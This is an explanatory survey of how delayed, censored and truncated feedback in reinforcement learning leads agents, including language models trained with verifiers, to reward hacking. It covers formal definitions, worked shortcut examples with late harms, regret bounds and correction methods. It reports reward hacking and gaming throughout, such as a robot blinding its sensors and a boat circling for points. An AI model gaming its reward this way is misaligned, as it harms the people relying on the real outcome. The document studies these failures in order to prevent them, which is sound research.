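# Delayed, censored and truncated feedback in reinforcement learning, and how it leads to reward hacking

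## Background: what the agent is trained on and how harms drop out of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number that a person or another program assigns, and training adjusts the learner's behaviour so that it collects more. Researchers have applied the method to games, robotics and medicine, and AI companies use it to train language models.

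The rewards a learner receives can leave out some of an action's effects. A harm may come to light months after the action (delayed feedback), happen where nobody is measuring (censored feedback), or happen after the training episode has ended (truncation). Actions with such harms look better in the training data than they are, so training can make them more common. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on the rewards used in training but badly on what the designers wanted.

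### Agents, rewards and returns

The program that learns is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each time step, the agent observes the current *state* of the environment, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, and the environment moves to a new state. For example, the agent could control a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its state could be the charge left in the robot's battery, its actions could be searching, waiting and recharging, and its reward could be 1 for every can and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot.

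A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that an agent uses to choose an action in each state. The usual mathematical model of this setup is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and a rule that assigns rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *bandit* is the special case with a single state, so the agent faces the same choice again after each reward, like a gambler in front of a row of slot machines.

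An *episode* is one self-contained run, such as a game of chess, after which the environment resets. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, or over the agent's lifetime if the task has no natural end. Later rewards often count for less, and a *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now. With γ = 1, there is no discounting.

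The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return. It has to estimate that expectation, in the simplest case by trying an action many times and averaging the returns that follow. Missing rewards distort the estimate because the average includes only what was recorded. The *true return* counts every consequence the designer cares about, recorded or not. The *recorded return*, which is the only one training can optimize, counts only the rewards that reach the learner.

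### Reward hacking

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates reward hacking with an imaginary office robot that earns reward when it finds no mess. The robot might disable its own vision or cover the mess with something it cannot see through. In both cases the mess remains, but the robot no longer detects it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna et al., 2017) describes a real case, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

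Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare the true reward function with a *proxy*, the reward function that the training uses in its place. Write J_true(π) for the expected true return of a policy π and J_proxy(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two reward functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ such that

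J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Moving from π to π′ raises the score and makes the outcome worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would rather have the two rooms. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no hacking is possible as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because the one missing room can never outweigh a difference in the rooms that count. A reward function can therefore omit something the owner values and still be safe to maximise.

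The reassurance no longer holds once random policies are allowed. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 under the two-room proxy and 0.5 in true value. A robot that always cleans the kitchen gets 0 under the proxy and 1 in true value. The proxy therefore ranks the first robot higher, even though its true value is lower. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value.

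Almost every imperfect reward is therefore hackable in the formal sense, so the label is of limited use. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and they call their definition arguably too strict because it counts pairs of policies that no training run would reach. For example, a dishwashing agent is unlikely to solve climate change, even if its proxy reward would undervalue doing so. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) raises the related objection that a hackable pair can exist whether the trained policy does well or badly.

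Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a different test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates and describes as less strict. Its baseline is a reference policy under which the proxy correlates with the true reward. Reward hacking occurs if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

When feedback is missing, the proxy is the recorded return. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the recorded return while lowering the true return.

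### Delayed, censored and truncated feedback

*Delayed feedback* is a reward that reaches the learner some time after the action that caused it. In *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2021) model it by letting the feedback from episode k arrive at time k + τ, where the delay τ is random. Their example is a doctor who doesn't learn how a patient responded to a new treatment until the next clinic visit, and has to treat other patients in the meantime. *Regret* is the total reward a learner loses while it learns, compared with the best fixed policy. If all feedback eventually arrives and the average delay is finite, they prove an upper bound on the extra regret caused by delays for a broad class of algorithms.

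The *observation window* is the time after an action during which its consequences can still be recorded. It often closes before all of them have arrived. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017) separates a setting where every conversion (such as a purchase following an online recommendation) is eventually observed from one where conversions become unobservable after m steps, so any that take longer are never recorded. The paper calls the second setting censored, as statisticians would, but in reinforcement learning it is useful to keep that word for something else.

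*Censored feedback* is a reward that the environment generates but the learner cannot see because of the action it took or the situation it is in. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who gives rewards and then leaves the room. The agent stops seeing rewards, but the task has not changed, since the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. Waiting does not help, because the missing rewards will not arrive later.

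*Truncation* means ending an episode, or a language model's response, at a fixed limit before the task has ended. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes truncation from termination. An episode terminates when it reaches a final state, after which there are no more rewards. When an episode is truncated, the rewards and harms that would have followed go uncounted unless the algorithm allows for them.

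### Late consequences and late reports

In this literature, "delayed reward" can also mean that the consequence itself comes late, even though it is recorded immediately and completely when it happens. A win in chess, for example, comes dozens of moves after the move that secured it. Discounting rewards and summing them into a return are meant to handle such cases, but it is still hard to work out which of the many earlier moves deserves the credit, which is known as the *credit assignment problem*. *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how the signal from a late reward becomes diluted over the steps that led to it, and *SpikeCredit* (2026) points out that many different step-by-step explanations fit the same final outcome. This problem makes learning slow and unreliable, but the data still includes the harm or benefit.

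A harm can happen immediately but be reported late. A drug may damage the liver on the first day, and the blood test may come back a month later. A designer who discounts future harms has no reason to discount this one, because it happened on the first day.

Late consequences and late reports need to be distinguished when the question is which rewards enter the return. A consequence drops out if the episode stops before it happens, as does a report that arrives after the learner has finalized the return. Lengthening the episode helps capture late consequences, but not necessarily late reports. The distinction matters less when the question is how to act on stale information. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) treats delays in observing the state, in computing the action and before the action takes effect as interchangeable, because only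 their total affects what the agent should do.

### Sparse rewards and noisy rewards

Missing feedback also differs from sparse reward. A reward is *sparse* if it is almost always zero, as in a maze that gives a reward only at the exit. The agent may wander for a long time before it learns anything, but once it reaches the exit, it sees the full reward. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) stress this difference in *Beyond Optimism*, since an unobservable reward still counts towards the goal and the agent can collect it repeatedly without finding out. In one of their examples, the visible rewards are plentiful and informative, but an agent still settles for the smaller of two prizes because it cannot see what either is worth.

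*Noise* is random error in the reward. If a sensor overestimates as often and by as much as it underestimates, the errors cancel on average, and a hundred times as many observations make the typical error in the average ten times smaller. Most reinforcement learning methods tolerate this kind of error. Everitt and colleagues reserve the term "corrupt reward" for the harder case in which the observed reward may not be an unbiased estimate of the true one. The boat in the lagoon got the same misleading score on every lap, so its error was not random.

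### A shortcut with a late harm

In an example with invented numbers, an agent repeatedly chooses between a careful action and a shortcut. The careful action always gives a reward of 0.6. The shortcut gives a reward of 1 immediately but also causes a harm of 2, which surfaces with probability 0.05 at each later step until it has surfaced. There is no discounting. Because the harm always surfaces eventually, the shortcut is worth 1 − 2 = −1, which is 1.6 less than the careful action.

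Now suppose the harm reaches the learner with probability p, and that the learner counts silence as no harm. The payoff of 1 arrives every time. On average the shortcut appears to be worth 1 − 2p, and it looks better than the careful action when

1 − 2p > 0.6, that is, when p < 0.2.

With an observation window of n steps, the harm surfaces in time with probability p = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Observation window | Share of harms recorded (p) | Apparent value of the shortcut | Action that looks better |
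|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.050 | 0.90 | shortcut |
| 4 steps | 0.185 | 0.63 | shortcut |
| 5 steps | 0.226 | 0.55 | careful |
| 14 steps | 0.512 | −0.02 | careful |
| 45 steps | 0.901 | −0.80 | careful |
| no limit | 1 | −1 | careful |

The switch comes at a window of between four and five steps, although the harm takes 20 steps on average to appear. A five-step window misses more than three quarters of the harms but is still long enough for the agent to choose correctly.

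At four steps, the example meets the definition of reward hacking. If the agent takes the shortcut with probability x, its recorded return is about 0.6 + 0.029x and its true return is 0.6 − 1.6x. Any shift towards the shortcut raises the recorded return slightly and lowers the true return by more than fifty times as much.

The window is only one possible cause of a given p. The average would be the same if a monitor happened to be watching in 18.5 per cent of the cases when the harm surfaces, or if the episode stopped four steps after the shortcut. The training data would look alike, but waiting longer would recover the missing harms only if the reports were still going to arrive.

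Discounting can make the shortcut the better action even when no data is missing. If the harm happens only when it surfaces, the discount factor applies to it, and the shortcut is better for γ below about 0.83 because the designer's own objective gives late harms so little weight. If the harm happens at once and only the report is late, the harm is not discounted, and the shortcut is worth −1 for any γ.

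### Why more data does not remove the bias

With a four-step window, an agent that tries the shortcut 100 times will see an average of about 0.63, with a typical error of about 0.08. In roughly three cases out of ten, the average is below 0.6 and the agent correctly avoids the shortcut by luck. After 10,000 tries, the typical error is below 0.01 and the average is below 0.6 in only about one case in ten thousand, so more data makes the agent choose the shortcut more consistently, even though it is the wrong choice.

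Better statistics on the same record cannot fix this without further assumptions. Suppose that in a second world the shortcut's harm surfaces within the first four steps exactly as often as before, but never after that. The shortcut is truly worth 0.63 there, and the agent should take it. The two worlds produce indistinguishable four-step records but require opposite choices. Someone who assumes that harms keep surfacing at 5 per cent a step can extrapolate from the first four steps and get the right answer in the original world, but that answer depends on an assumption that the four-step records cannot confirm.

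Everitt and colleagues prove a general result with the same kind of pairing. For any true reward function, they construct a mirror image in which good states are bad and bad states are good, together with a distortion that makes the observed rewards identical. The better an agent does under one reward function, the worse it does under the other. If every such distortion is possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. As they say, the theorem is not surprising, since it allows the observed reward to have no connection with the true one. But it shows that any positive result must assume some limit on how the observed rewards can be distorted.

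Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply the argument to language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker called the verifier tests a model's answer and gives a reward of 1 if it passes. They compare a case in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some accepted answers are wrong. The complete training record, including the model's parameters and gradients, has the same probability distribution in both cases. Any monitor that uses only that record will therefore raise an alarm equally often in both, and more observations from the same verifier do not help. Their result assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so its errors run in only one direction, much like those caused by unrecorded harms.

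### When missing feedback is harmless

Not every gap in the record leads to reward hacking. In the example, a record that includes half of all harms makes the shortcut look worth 0 instead of −1. That estimate is too high by 1, but the agent still chooses the careful action. In general, if the shortcut gives reward g, the careful action gives reward c and the harm has size h, the agent prefers the shortcut when p, the fraction of harms recorded, is less than (g − c)/h. Raising the harm from 2 to 20 lowers this threshold from 0.2 to 0.02. Large harms are therefore easier to learn from if the record includes a few of them, and the difficult cases are those where it includes almost none.

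The effect also depends on which other rewards go missing. If the recording system lost a random half of all rewards, gains and harms alike, and counted them as zero, the careful action would appear to be worth 0.3 and the shortcut −0.5. Both values would shrink, but the careful action would still rank higher. The learner in the example misranks the actions because it always sees the gain but seldom sees the harm.

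Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found a threshold of the same kind in RLVR. In their model, the checker passes some wrong answers and fails some correct ones, and the outcome depends on J, the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. If J is positive, errors slow learning but wrong answers still die out, while if J is negative, wrong answers take over. They trained a small language model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python code with artificial errors in the reward, and accuracy switched from rising to falling as J fell below zero. So a checker that passes 60 per cent of correct programs and 40 per cent of wrong ones would still train the model towards correct answers.

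That finding is only limited reassurance, because in the model all wrong answers have the same chance of passing. If one kind of wrong answer always passes and correct answers pass 60 per cent of the time, J can still be positive on average while that wrong answer has the highest expected reward. The same problem can arise when a harm goes unrecorded for one action but not for others.

Finally, an agent may never learn an action even when its reward favours that action. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses which outputs gain probability during policy-gradient training, the usual method for language models, in which each update raises the probability of outputs that score above the current average. In the paper's simplified setting, a wrong reward for an output has almost no effect over a given length of training if the starting policy is sufficiently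 unlikely to produce that output. An agent that hardly ever tries the shortcut may therefore finish training without learning it, even at p = 0.1. In the same analysis, some errors help by steering the policy away from mediocre outputs on which it would otherwise stall. Other errors do damage without any reward hacking, because an undeserved reward can keep the policy on a poor output for a long time even when the reward is too low to stop a better output from eventually replacing it.

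## Feedback that arrives late: the cost of waiting and the bias of not waiting

When a report on an action is late, a learner can wait for it before computing the action's return, or it can fill in an estimate and continue. Waiting slows learning. Filling in an estimate of no harm avoids the delay but favours actions whose harms take a long time to surface. Theorists have calculated how much reward a learner loses by learning more slowly, mostly for the case in which every report eventually arrives and the learner can match it to its episode.

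### What waiting costs

Over K episodes, let V* be the expected return of the best fixed policy and Vₖ the expected return of the policy that the learner uses in episode k. The regret is

R = (V* − V₁) + (V* − V₂) + … + (V* − V_K).

A learner that never improves loses the same amount in every episode, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K. With immediate feedback, many algorithms have regret of order √K. Running a hundred times as many episodes then increases the regret only tenfold, so the average loss per episode falls to a tenth.

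In a bandit problem, the regret that a delay adds depends on what the learner does while it waits. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) compares two standard algorithms. UCB (upper confidence bound) always takes the action with the highest plausible value given the reports so far. If each report takes d rounds to arrive, UCB can take a bad action for about d rounds before the results come in, then do the same with another. With m actions, the extra regret can grow in proportion to m × d. Successive elimination cycles through the remaining actions and drops one when the reports clearly rule it out. Reports on all the actions arrive in parallel, so the extra regret is only of order d. In a simulation with 20 actions, successive elimination began to outperform UCB at a delay of about 200 rounds.

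Their bound for successive elimination holds even if the average delay is infinite. If half the reports come back within ten rounds and the other half never do, the bound roughly doubles and gains a term for the ten rounds. The half that arrives is a fair sample of the whole if the delay does not depend on the reward.

For episodic decision processes, the bound that Howson and colleagues proved has the form

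regret ≲ (regret without delay) + c · E[τ],

where E[τ] is the average delay in episodes. The factor c depends on the number of states and actions, the length of an episode and the algorithm, but apart from logarithms it does not depend on the number of episodes. The cost is additive because the number of reports in transit stays roughly constant. If one report sets out per episode and takes 100 episodes on average, about 100 are on their way at any time, and Howson and colleagues show that the number rarely rises far above that. After 10,000 episodes, the learner has about as much data as an undelayed learner had after 9,900.

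The result from Howson and colleagues covers "optimistic" algorithms, which add a bonus to the estimated value of anything they have seen little of. A missing report keeps the bonus large for longer, so the learner keeps treating the action as uncertain. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, episodes of fixed length and rewards between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the learner knows the reward function but has to learn how actions change the state. Howson and colleagues describe the extension to unknown rewards as relatively straightforward. The delays must be independent of one another, with a finite average and the same distribution in every episode. That last condition is a problem for harms, because reports of harmful episodes would have to arrive as quickly, on average, as reports of harmless ones.

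Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback*, dropped this condition. They let the delays vary arbitrarily, even in step with the costs, and proved regret of order √(K + D), where D is the sum of all the delays. With K = 10,000 episodes and a delay of 100 episodes each, D is 1,000,000 and √(K + D) is about 1,005. Keeping the delay at 100 and adding episodes gives:

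| Episodes (K) | Total delay (D) | √(K + D) | Per episode | Per episode without delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,005 | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,050 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 | 100,499 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The loss per episode is √(101/K), so it still shrinks towards zero at the same rate as without delay. It would not shrink if the delay grew in proportion to K. When every report takes K episodes to arrive, D is K², and the bound grows in proportion to K, as the total loss does for a learner that never improves.

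The table shows only how the bound grows. The full expression, without constants and logarithms, is H²S√(AK) + (HSA)^¼ · H√D for episodes of H steps, S states and A actions. With ten steps, ten states and two actions, the first term at K = 10,000 is about 141,000. This exceeds the largest possible loss of 100,000, so the bound guarantees nothing useful without many more episodes. The delay term is about 38,000, so in this small problem a delay of 100 episodes adds about a quarter to the bound, much less than the tenfold increase in the table.

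The result assumes finitely many states and actions, episodes of equal length, a cost between 0 and 1 for each step, and transition probabilities that are unknown but fixed. Costs may change from episode to episode, but an adversary sets all costs and delays before learning starts and cannot react to the learner's random choices. The learner sees its states and actions as soon as an episode ends, and only the costs are late. It sees costs only for the actions it took, and all the costs of an episode arrive together. The result also assumes that the learner knows K and D in advance and that no single delay exceeds √D (1,000 in the example), but Jin and colleagues say that standard techniques remove these conditions.

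The square root comes from a trade-off in how far the learner moves its policy at each update. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, compared the real learner with an imaginary one that gets every report at once and can even look one episode ahead. With step size η, the imaginary learner has regret of about 1/η, because small steps make it slow to settle on a good policy. The real learner falls behind it by about η for each report that is missing in each episode. An episode with delay d is missing for about d + 1 episodes, so the total gap is about η(K + D). Adding the two gives

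regret ≈ 1/η + η(K + D),

which is smallest at η = 1/√(K + D) and then equals 2√(K + D). Longer delays call for smaller steps. This version of the argument is for a learner that eventually sees the costs of all actions. For one that sees only the costs of its own actions, the 2020 paper could guarantee only (K + D)^⅔, which in the example is about 10,070, more than the number of episodes. Jin and colleagues closed that gap.

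Their algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem over the whole decision process, which takes a lot of computation. *Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization and Improved Regret for Adversarial MDP* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Sotnikov, 2023) reached the same order of regret with policy optimisation, the family of methods that includes PPO, which developers also use on language models. By the time a report arrives, the policy has changed. If the agent took an action with probability 0.1 then and takes it with probability 0.5 now, the method multiplies the usual loss estimate by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which keeps rare old reports from causing large swings. PPO with this change also did better than unmodified PPO on simulated robots.

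These guarantees depend on the learner receiving a report even when no harm occurred, which seldom happens in practice. In the model of Jin and colleagues, the learner receives a report for a cost of 0 just as it does for a cost of 1. But a patient with no side effects may never call the clinic, and that silence could mean either that there is no harm or that the harm has yet to appear.

### Counting "no harm yet" as "no harm"

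Suppose the learner doesn't wait, and enters a harm of zero for each action until a report arrives. If an action does harm h on average and was taken a steps ago, the expected recorded harm is

F(a) · h,

where F(a) is the probability that a harm has surfaced within a steps. Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays*, derive the same formula for late rewards. F(a) is smaller for slow harms, so two equally harmful actions can end up with very different values.

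The shortcut in the earlier example has a harm of 2 that surfaces with probability 0.05 per step. Suppose a second shortcut is identical except that its harm surfaces with probability 0.5 per step. Both have a true value of −1, but ten steps after the action, the quick-harm shortcut has an apparent value of about −1.00 and the slow-harm shortcut 0.20. An agent that chooses by apparent value will therefore pick the slow-harm shortcut. With hundreds of possible actions, those with the highest apparent values will tend to be the ones whose harms take longest to show.

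The mistake can be temporary if the learner corrects its old records as harms come in. If an agent takes the original shortcut at every step, the shortcut's recorded payoff will on average fall below the careful action's 0.6 after eight tries. The agent then switches to the careful action, having lost 8 × 1.6 = 12.8 in true return. The harms that arrive later are further evidence that switching was right.

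This self-correction fails when most of the tries are always recent. If a service grows so that the number of shortcuts rises by 30 per cent each step, only about 19 per cent of the harms from past shortcuts have surfaced at any moment, and the shortcut's estimated value stays at about 0.63 however long the service runs. Every harm is eventually reported, but the average never catches up. The correction fails once growth exceeds about 27 per cent per step. A learner that uses each record once, shortly after the action, and then discards it has the same problem even without growth.

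Averaging only the reports that have arrived doesn't solve this either. In their bandit paper, Lancewicki and colleagues simulated three actions whose rewards were 0 or 1. For the best action, rewards of 1 took 5,000 rounds to arrive and rewards of 0 arrived immediately. For the two worse actions, it was the other way round. So for the first 5,000 rounds, the best action appeared to fail every time and the others appeared to succeed every time. UCB favoured the worse actions early on and never made up the loss over the 60,000 rounds. Successive elimination, which coped well with delays that were independent of the reward, did even worse. It permanently discarded the best action and so lost reward in every later round. They mention clinical trials as a real setting where delay and outcome are related, because some side effects take longer than others to appear.

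### Delayed purchases in online advertising

The best-studied real case is online advertising. Advertisers want to know which adverts lead to conversions, such as purchases. A click comes within seconds, but a purchase may come much later. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) puts the delay at up to a month. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that in a dataset released by the advertising company Criteo in 2020, 58.7 per cent of the conversions came in the first day and the rest were spread fairly evenly over a long period. Waiting 30 days for the true labels leaves a model badly out of date, but treating every click that hasn't yet led to a purchase as a failure biases it.

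In advertising, the late event is a benefit. A learner that counts "no purchase yet" as "no purchase" undervalues adverts for slow-selling products, so the advertiser loses sales. Manegueu and colleagues point out that customers typically take longer to buy the more expensive and rewarding products. When the late event is a harm, the same mistake makes the learner overvalue actions that do their damage slowly. The statistical methods also apply to late harms, but advertising experiments measure how much money a correction recovers, not how well it prevents an agent from learning harmful behaviour.

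One remedy is to model the delay explicitly. Suppose 10 per cent of clicks lead to a purchase eventually and 58.7 per cent of purchases come on the first day. A user who hasn't bought anything after a day still has a chance of

0.1 × 0.413 / (1 − 0.1 × 0.587) ≈ 0.044

of buying later, so the click should count as 4.4 per cent of a purchase and not as a failure. The 2014 paper introduced a model of this type, in which the time since the click helps decide whether to treat a silent user as a negative example.

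*Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes another approach, which is to record a failure immediately and add a positive record if the purchase comes later. This keeps the model up to date, but each buyer appears twice, once as a failure and once as a success. After all the purchases are in, a true purchase rate of 10 per cent therefore appears as 1 in 11, or 9.1 per cent. That error is small for rare events and easy to correct, but until the late records arrive, the bias is as large as before.

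### Dividing by the chance of having been recorded

The general correction is short. Let Y be 1 if an action leads to a harm and 0 otherwise, let h be the size of the harm, and let q be the probability that a harm which will eventually surface has done so by now. The expected recorded harm is h · P(Y = 1) · q. Dividing each recorded harm by q gives

h · P(Y = 1) · q / q = h · P(Y = 1),

the true expected harm. Each recorded harm stands in for the others like it that have not yet surfaced.

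In the shortcut example with a four-step window, q is 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185 and the average recorded harm is 0.371. Dividing the recorded harm by q gives 0.371/0.185 = 2, which restores the shortcut's true value of −1.

The accuracy of the result depends on the assumed delay. If the learner wrongly assumes that harms surface with probability 0.5 per step, it will calculate q as 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375 and the harm as 0.371/0.9375 = 0.396. The shortcut then looks worth 0.604, just above the careful action's 0.6, so the learner picks it again. Only a large error causes the wrong choice in this example, since any assumed probability up to about 0.48 per step, nearly ten times the true one, still leads to the careful action. A smaller error would be enough if the harm were smaller or the gain from the shortcut were larger.

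A single correction for delay can also misrank actions whose delays differ. Suppose 5 per cent of users buy product A and 4 per cent buy product B, but 40 per cent of A's purchases come on the first day, against 80 per cent of B's. The first day's data then show purchase rates of 2.0 per cent for A and 3.2 per cent for B. Dividing both by the average first-day share in the Criteo data, 0.587, gives 3.4 and 5.5 per cent, so B still looks better. Recovering the true rates requires dividing each by its own product's first-day share. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that real delays differ between advertisers, have long tails, often fit no standard family of distributions and can change over time.

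The correction increases variance. With the four-step window, a recorded harm counts as 2/0.185 = 10.8 and no recorded harm counts as 0, so the typical error of the estimate from a single try rises from 0.8 to 4.2. After 100 tries, the error is 0.42 with this window and 0.87 with a one-step window, where q is 0.05. Unlike the bias, this error shrinks as data accumulate. But if the record contains no harms, dividing by q still gives zero. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 tries and has a 5 per cent chance of surfacing in time appears in the record about once in 20,000 tries, and until it appears, the correction has no effect.

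When tries have different ages, pooling them cuts the noise. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* divides the total number of recorded conversions by the number of tries, with each try weighted by the chance that its conversion would have been recorded by now. For 100 shortcuts taken one step ago and another 100 taken 45 steps ago, correcting each try separately and averaging gives a typical error of about 0.44 in the estimated harm, because the few reports from recent tries get very large weights. Pooling counts the 200 tries as about 95 and reduces the typical error to about 0.08. The method requires the delay distribution in advance and assumes that all actions share it.

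### Delays longer than the log

Designers usually have to estimate q from past records, which are also cut off. If the log follows each action for only four steps, every harm in it surfaced within four steps, so a designer who treats the log as complete will set q to 1 for a four-step window and correct nothing. If the log covers 45 steps, it contains 90 per cent of the harms, and about 20.6 per cent of those surfaced within four steps. Dividing 0.371 by 0.206 gives an estimated harm of 1.80, which is 10 per cent too low because the log misses the other 10 per cent.

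Manegueu and colleagues point out that an action whose rewards never arrive looks the same in any log as one that brings no reward. To rule out the first case, they assume that the chance that a report is still outstanding after m steps is at most m^−α, and that the designer knows α. If α is 0.25, for example, as many as one report in ten may still be outstanding after 10,000 steps. Their algorithm, PatientBandits, adds an allowance for outstanding reports to each action's confidence bound. When α is at least 0.5, regret over T rounds is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, as in an ordinary bandit. When α is smaller, any algorithm has a regret of at least T^(1−α)/8 on some problems. Their analysis allows delays to differ between actions but requires each action's delay to be independent of its reward.

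The algorithm that Lancewicki and colleagues propose in the bandit paper needs no model of the delays. It estimates each action's value twice, first assuming that every missing report is the best possible and then that every one is the worst. It drops an action only if its best case is below another action's worst case, after allowing for random error. For shortcuts taken four steps ago, the best case is that no more harms will follow, which gives 0.63, and the worst case is −1. The careful action's 0.6 lies in between, so the algorithm keeps trying both actions. A step later the shortcut's best case has fallen to 0.55, which is below 0.6, and enough data of that age would let the algorithm drop the shortcut. Harms that are still pending never lead the algorithm to prefer the shortcut.

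The extra regret depends on how long nearly all the reports take to arrive. If the best action is better than the next by Δ, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1, the bound includes the time by which a share 1 − Δ/4 of the reports has arrived. For Δ = 0.2, that share is 95 per cent. Lancewicki and colleagues also prove that some waiting is unavoidable. They construct pairs of problems that have different best actions but cannot be told apart until the late reports arrive, so every algorithm must lose reward in at least one problem of each pair. In the simulation with delays of 5,000 rounds, the best-case and worst-case method had less regret than UCB. *Merit-based Fair Combinatorial Semi-Bandit with Unrestricted Feedback Delays* (2024) extends the method to a learner that chooses several actions at once and must share its choices among them according to merit.

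The method requires known limits on the size of a reward or harm, and the share of feedback that is missing must become small. If nobody reports when no harm occurs, or if some rewards never arrive, the range between the best and worst case stays wide and the learner cannot decide. When outcomes take years, designers often train on a rating that someone gives before the outcome is known.

### Which action caused the late harm

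So far, each report has been labelled with the action that caused it. Without that label, a complete record can mislead the learner as badly as an incomplete one. Suppose the agent picks the shortcut at random a fraction x of the time, and the learner charges each harm to whatever action the agent is taking when the harm surfaces. In the long run, harm averages 2x per step. This average is the same for careful and shortcut steps, because the agent's current choice is independent of its earlier ones. The learner therefore values the shortcut at 1 − 2x and the careful action at 0.6 − 2x. The shortcut is ahead by 0.4 whatever the value of x, so the agent moves towards always taking it, even though the learner has recorded every harm in full.

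Wu, Farooq and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in mobile networks in *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for O-RAN Control under Stochastic Reward Feedback*. Their agent divides bandwidth and computing capacity among users, and the effects on speed and latency appear in the measurements after a variable delay. They train a neural network on past delays to predict the current one, then assign each late reward to the state and action that probably produced it before the agent learns from it. They tested three common reinforcement learning algorithms with and without this correction, using delays modelled on measurements from a real test network. The correction cut violations of the latency limits by up to 25 per cent. The results are experimental, with no regret bound, and the predictor needs observed delays to learn from.

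The standard way to avoid labels is to credit every action with all the rewards that come after it. If the episode is long enough to include all the harms, this is right on average, since rewards caused by other actions affect both sides of the comparison equally, but it is noisy. In an episode of 100 choices, with the agent taking the shortcut half the time, the other 99 choices typically shift the return by about 8, five times the difference of 1.6 that the learner must detect. Longer delays add noise because more unrelated actions fall between an action and its effect.

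Reward redistribution reduces this noise by moving rewards closer to the actions that earned them. The best-known method is RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2018. It trains a neural network to predict an episode's return from the steps so far, and rewards the agent at each step with the change in that prediction. If a move in a game raises the predicted final score from 10 to 15, the agent immediately gets a reward of 5. The changes add up to the final prediction, so when that prediction matches the actual return, the episode's total reward stays the same. Every policy then keeps its expected return, and the best policy remains the best. In the ideal case, the expected sum of later rewards is zero, so the agent can judge an action by its immediate reward alone.

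Redistribution preserves the recorded return. If the harm surfaces after the return has been finalised, the network never learns to predict it and no step receives a penalty. With the four-step window, the shortcut still averages 0.63 however the method spreads the return over the steps. RUDDER can help an agent learn faster from a late harm that is in the data, but if the harm is missing, it can also speed up learning of the wrong behaviour.

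Language-model agents face the same credit problem when they take many steps, such as a series of web searches, and receive one reward at the end. GRPO, a common training algorithm, gives every action in an attempt the same credit, based on whether the attempt did better than others at the same task. A good search is therefore penalized if a later bad one makes the attempt fail. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *From Outcomes to Actions* that GRPO became unstable as the number of steps grew. Their alternative, Hindsight Policy Optimization, treats actions with similar meanings, such as two phrasings of the same question, as nearly the same action, and gives more credit to actions typical of successful attempts. This made training less noisy and more stable. The method judges success by the recorded reward, so, like RUDDER, it misses harms that surface later.

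Other delay-aware methods deal with agents that receive their observations late. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (Chen, Meng et al., 2023) stresses that this is a different problem from late feedback. An agent with late feedback still sees its current state when it acts, and only its learning is delayed, whereas an agent with late observations has to act on old information. The usual solution is to redefine the state as the last observed state plus all the actions taken since, but with four possible actions and a delay of five steps, this multiplies the number of states by 4⁵ = 1,024.

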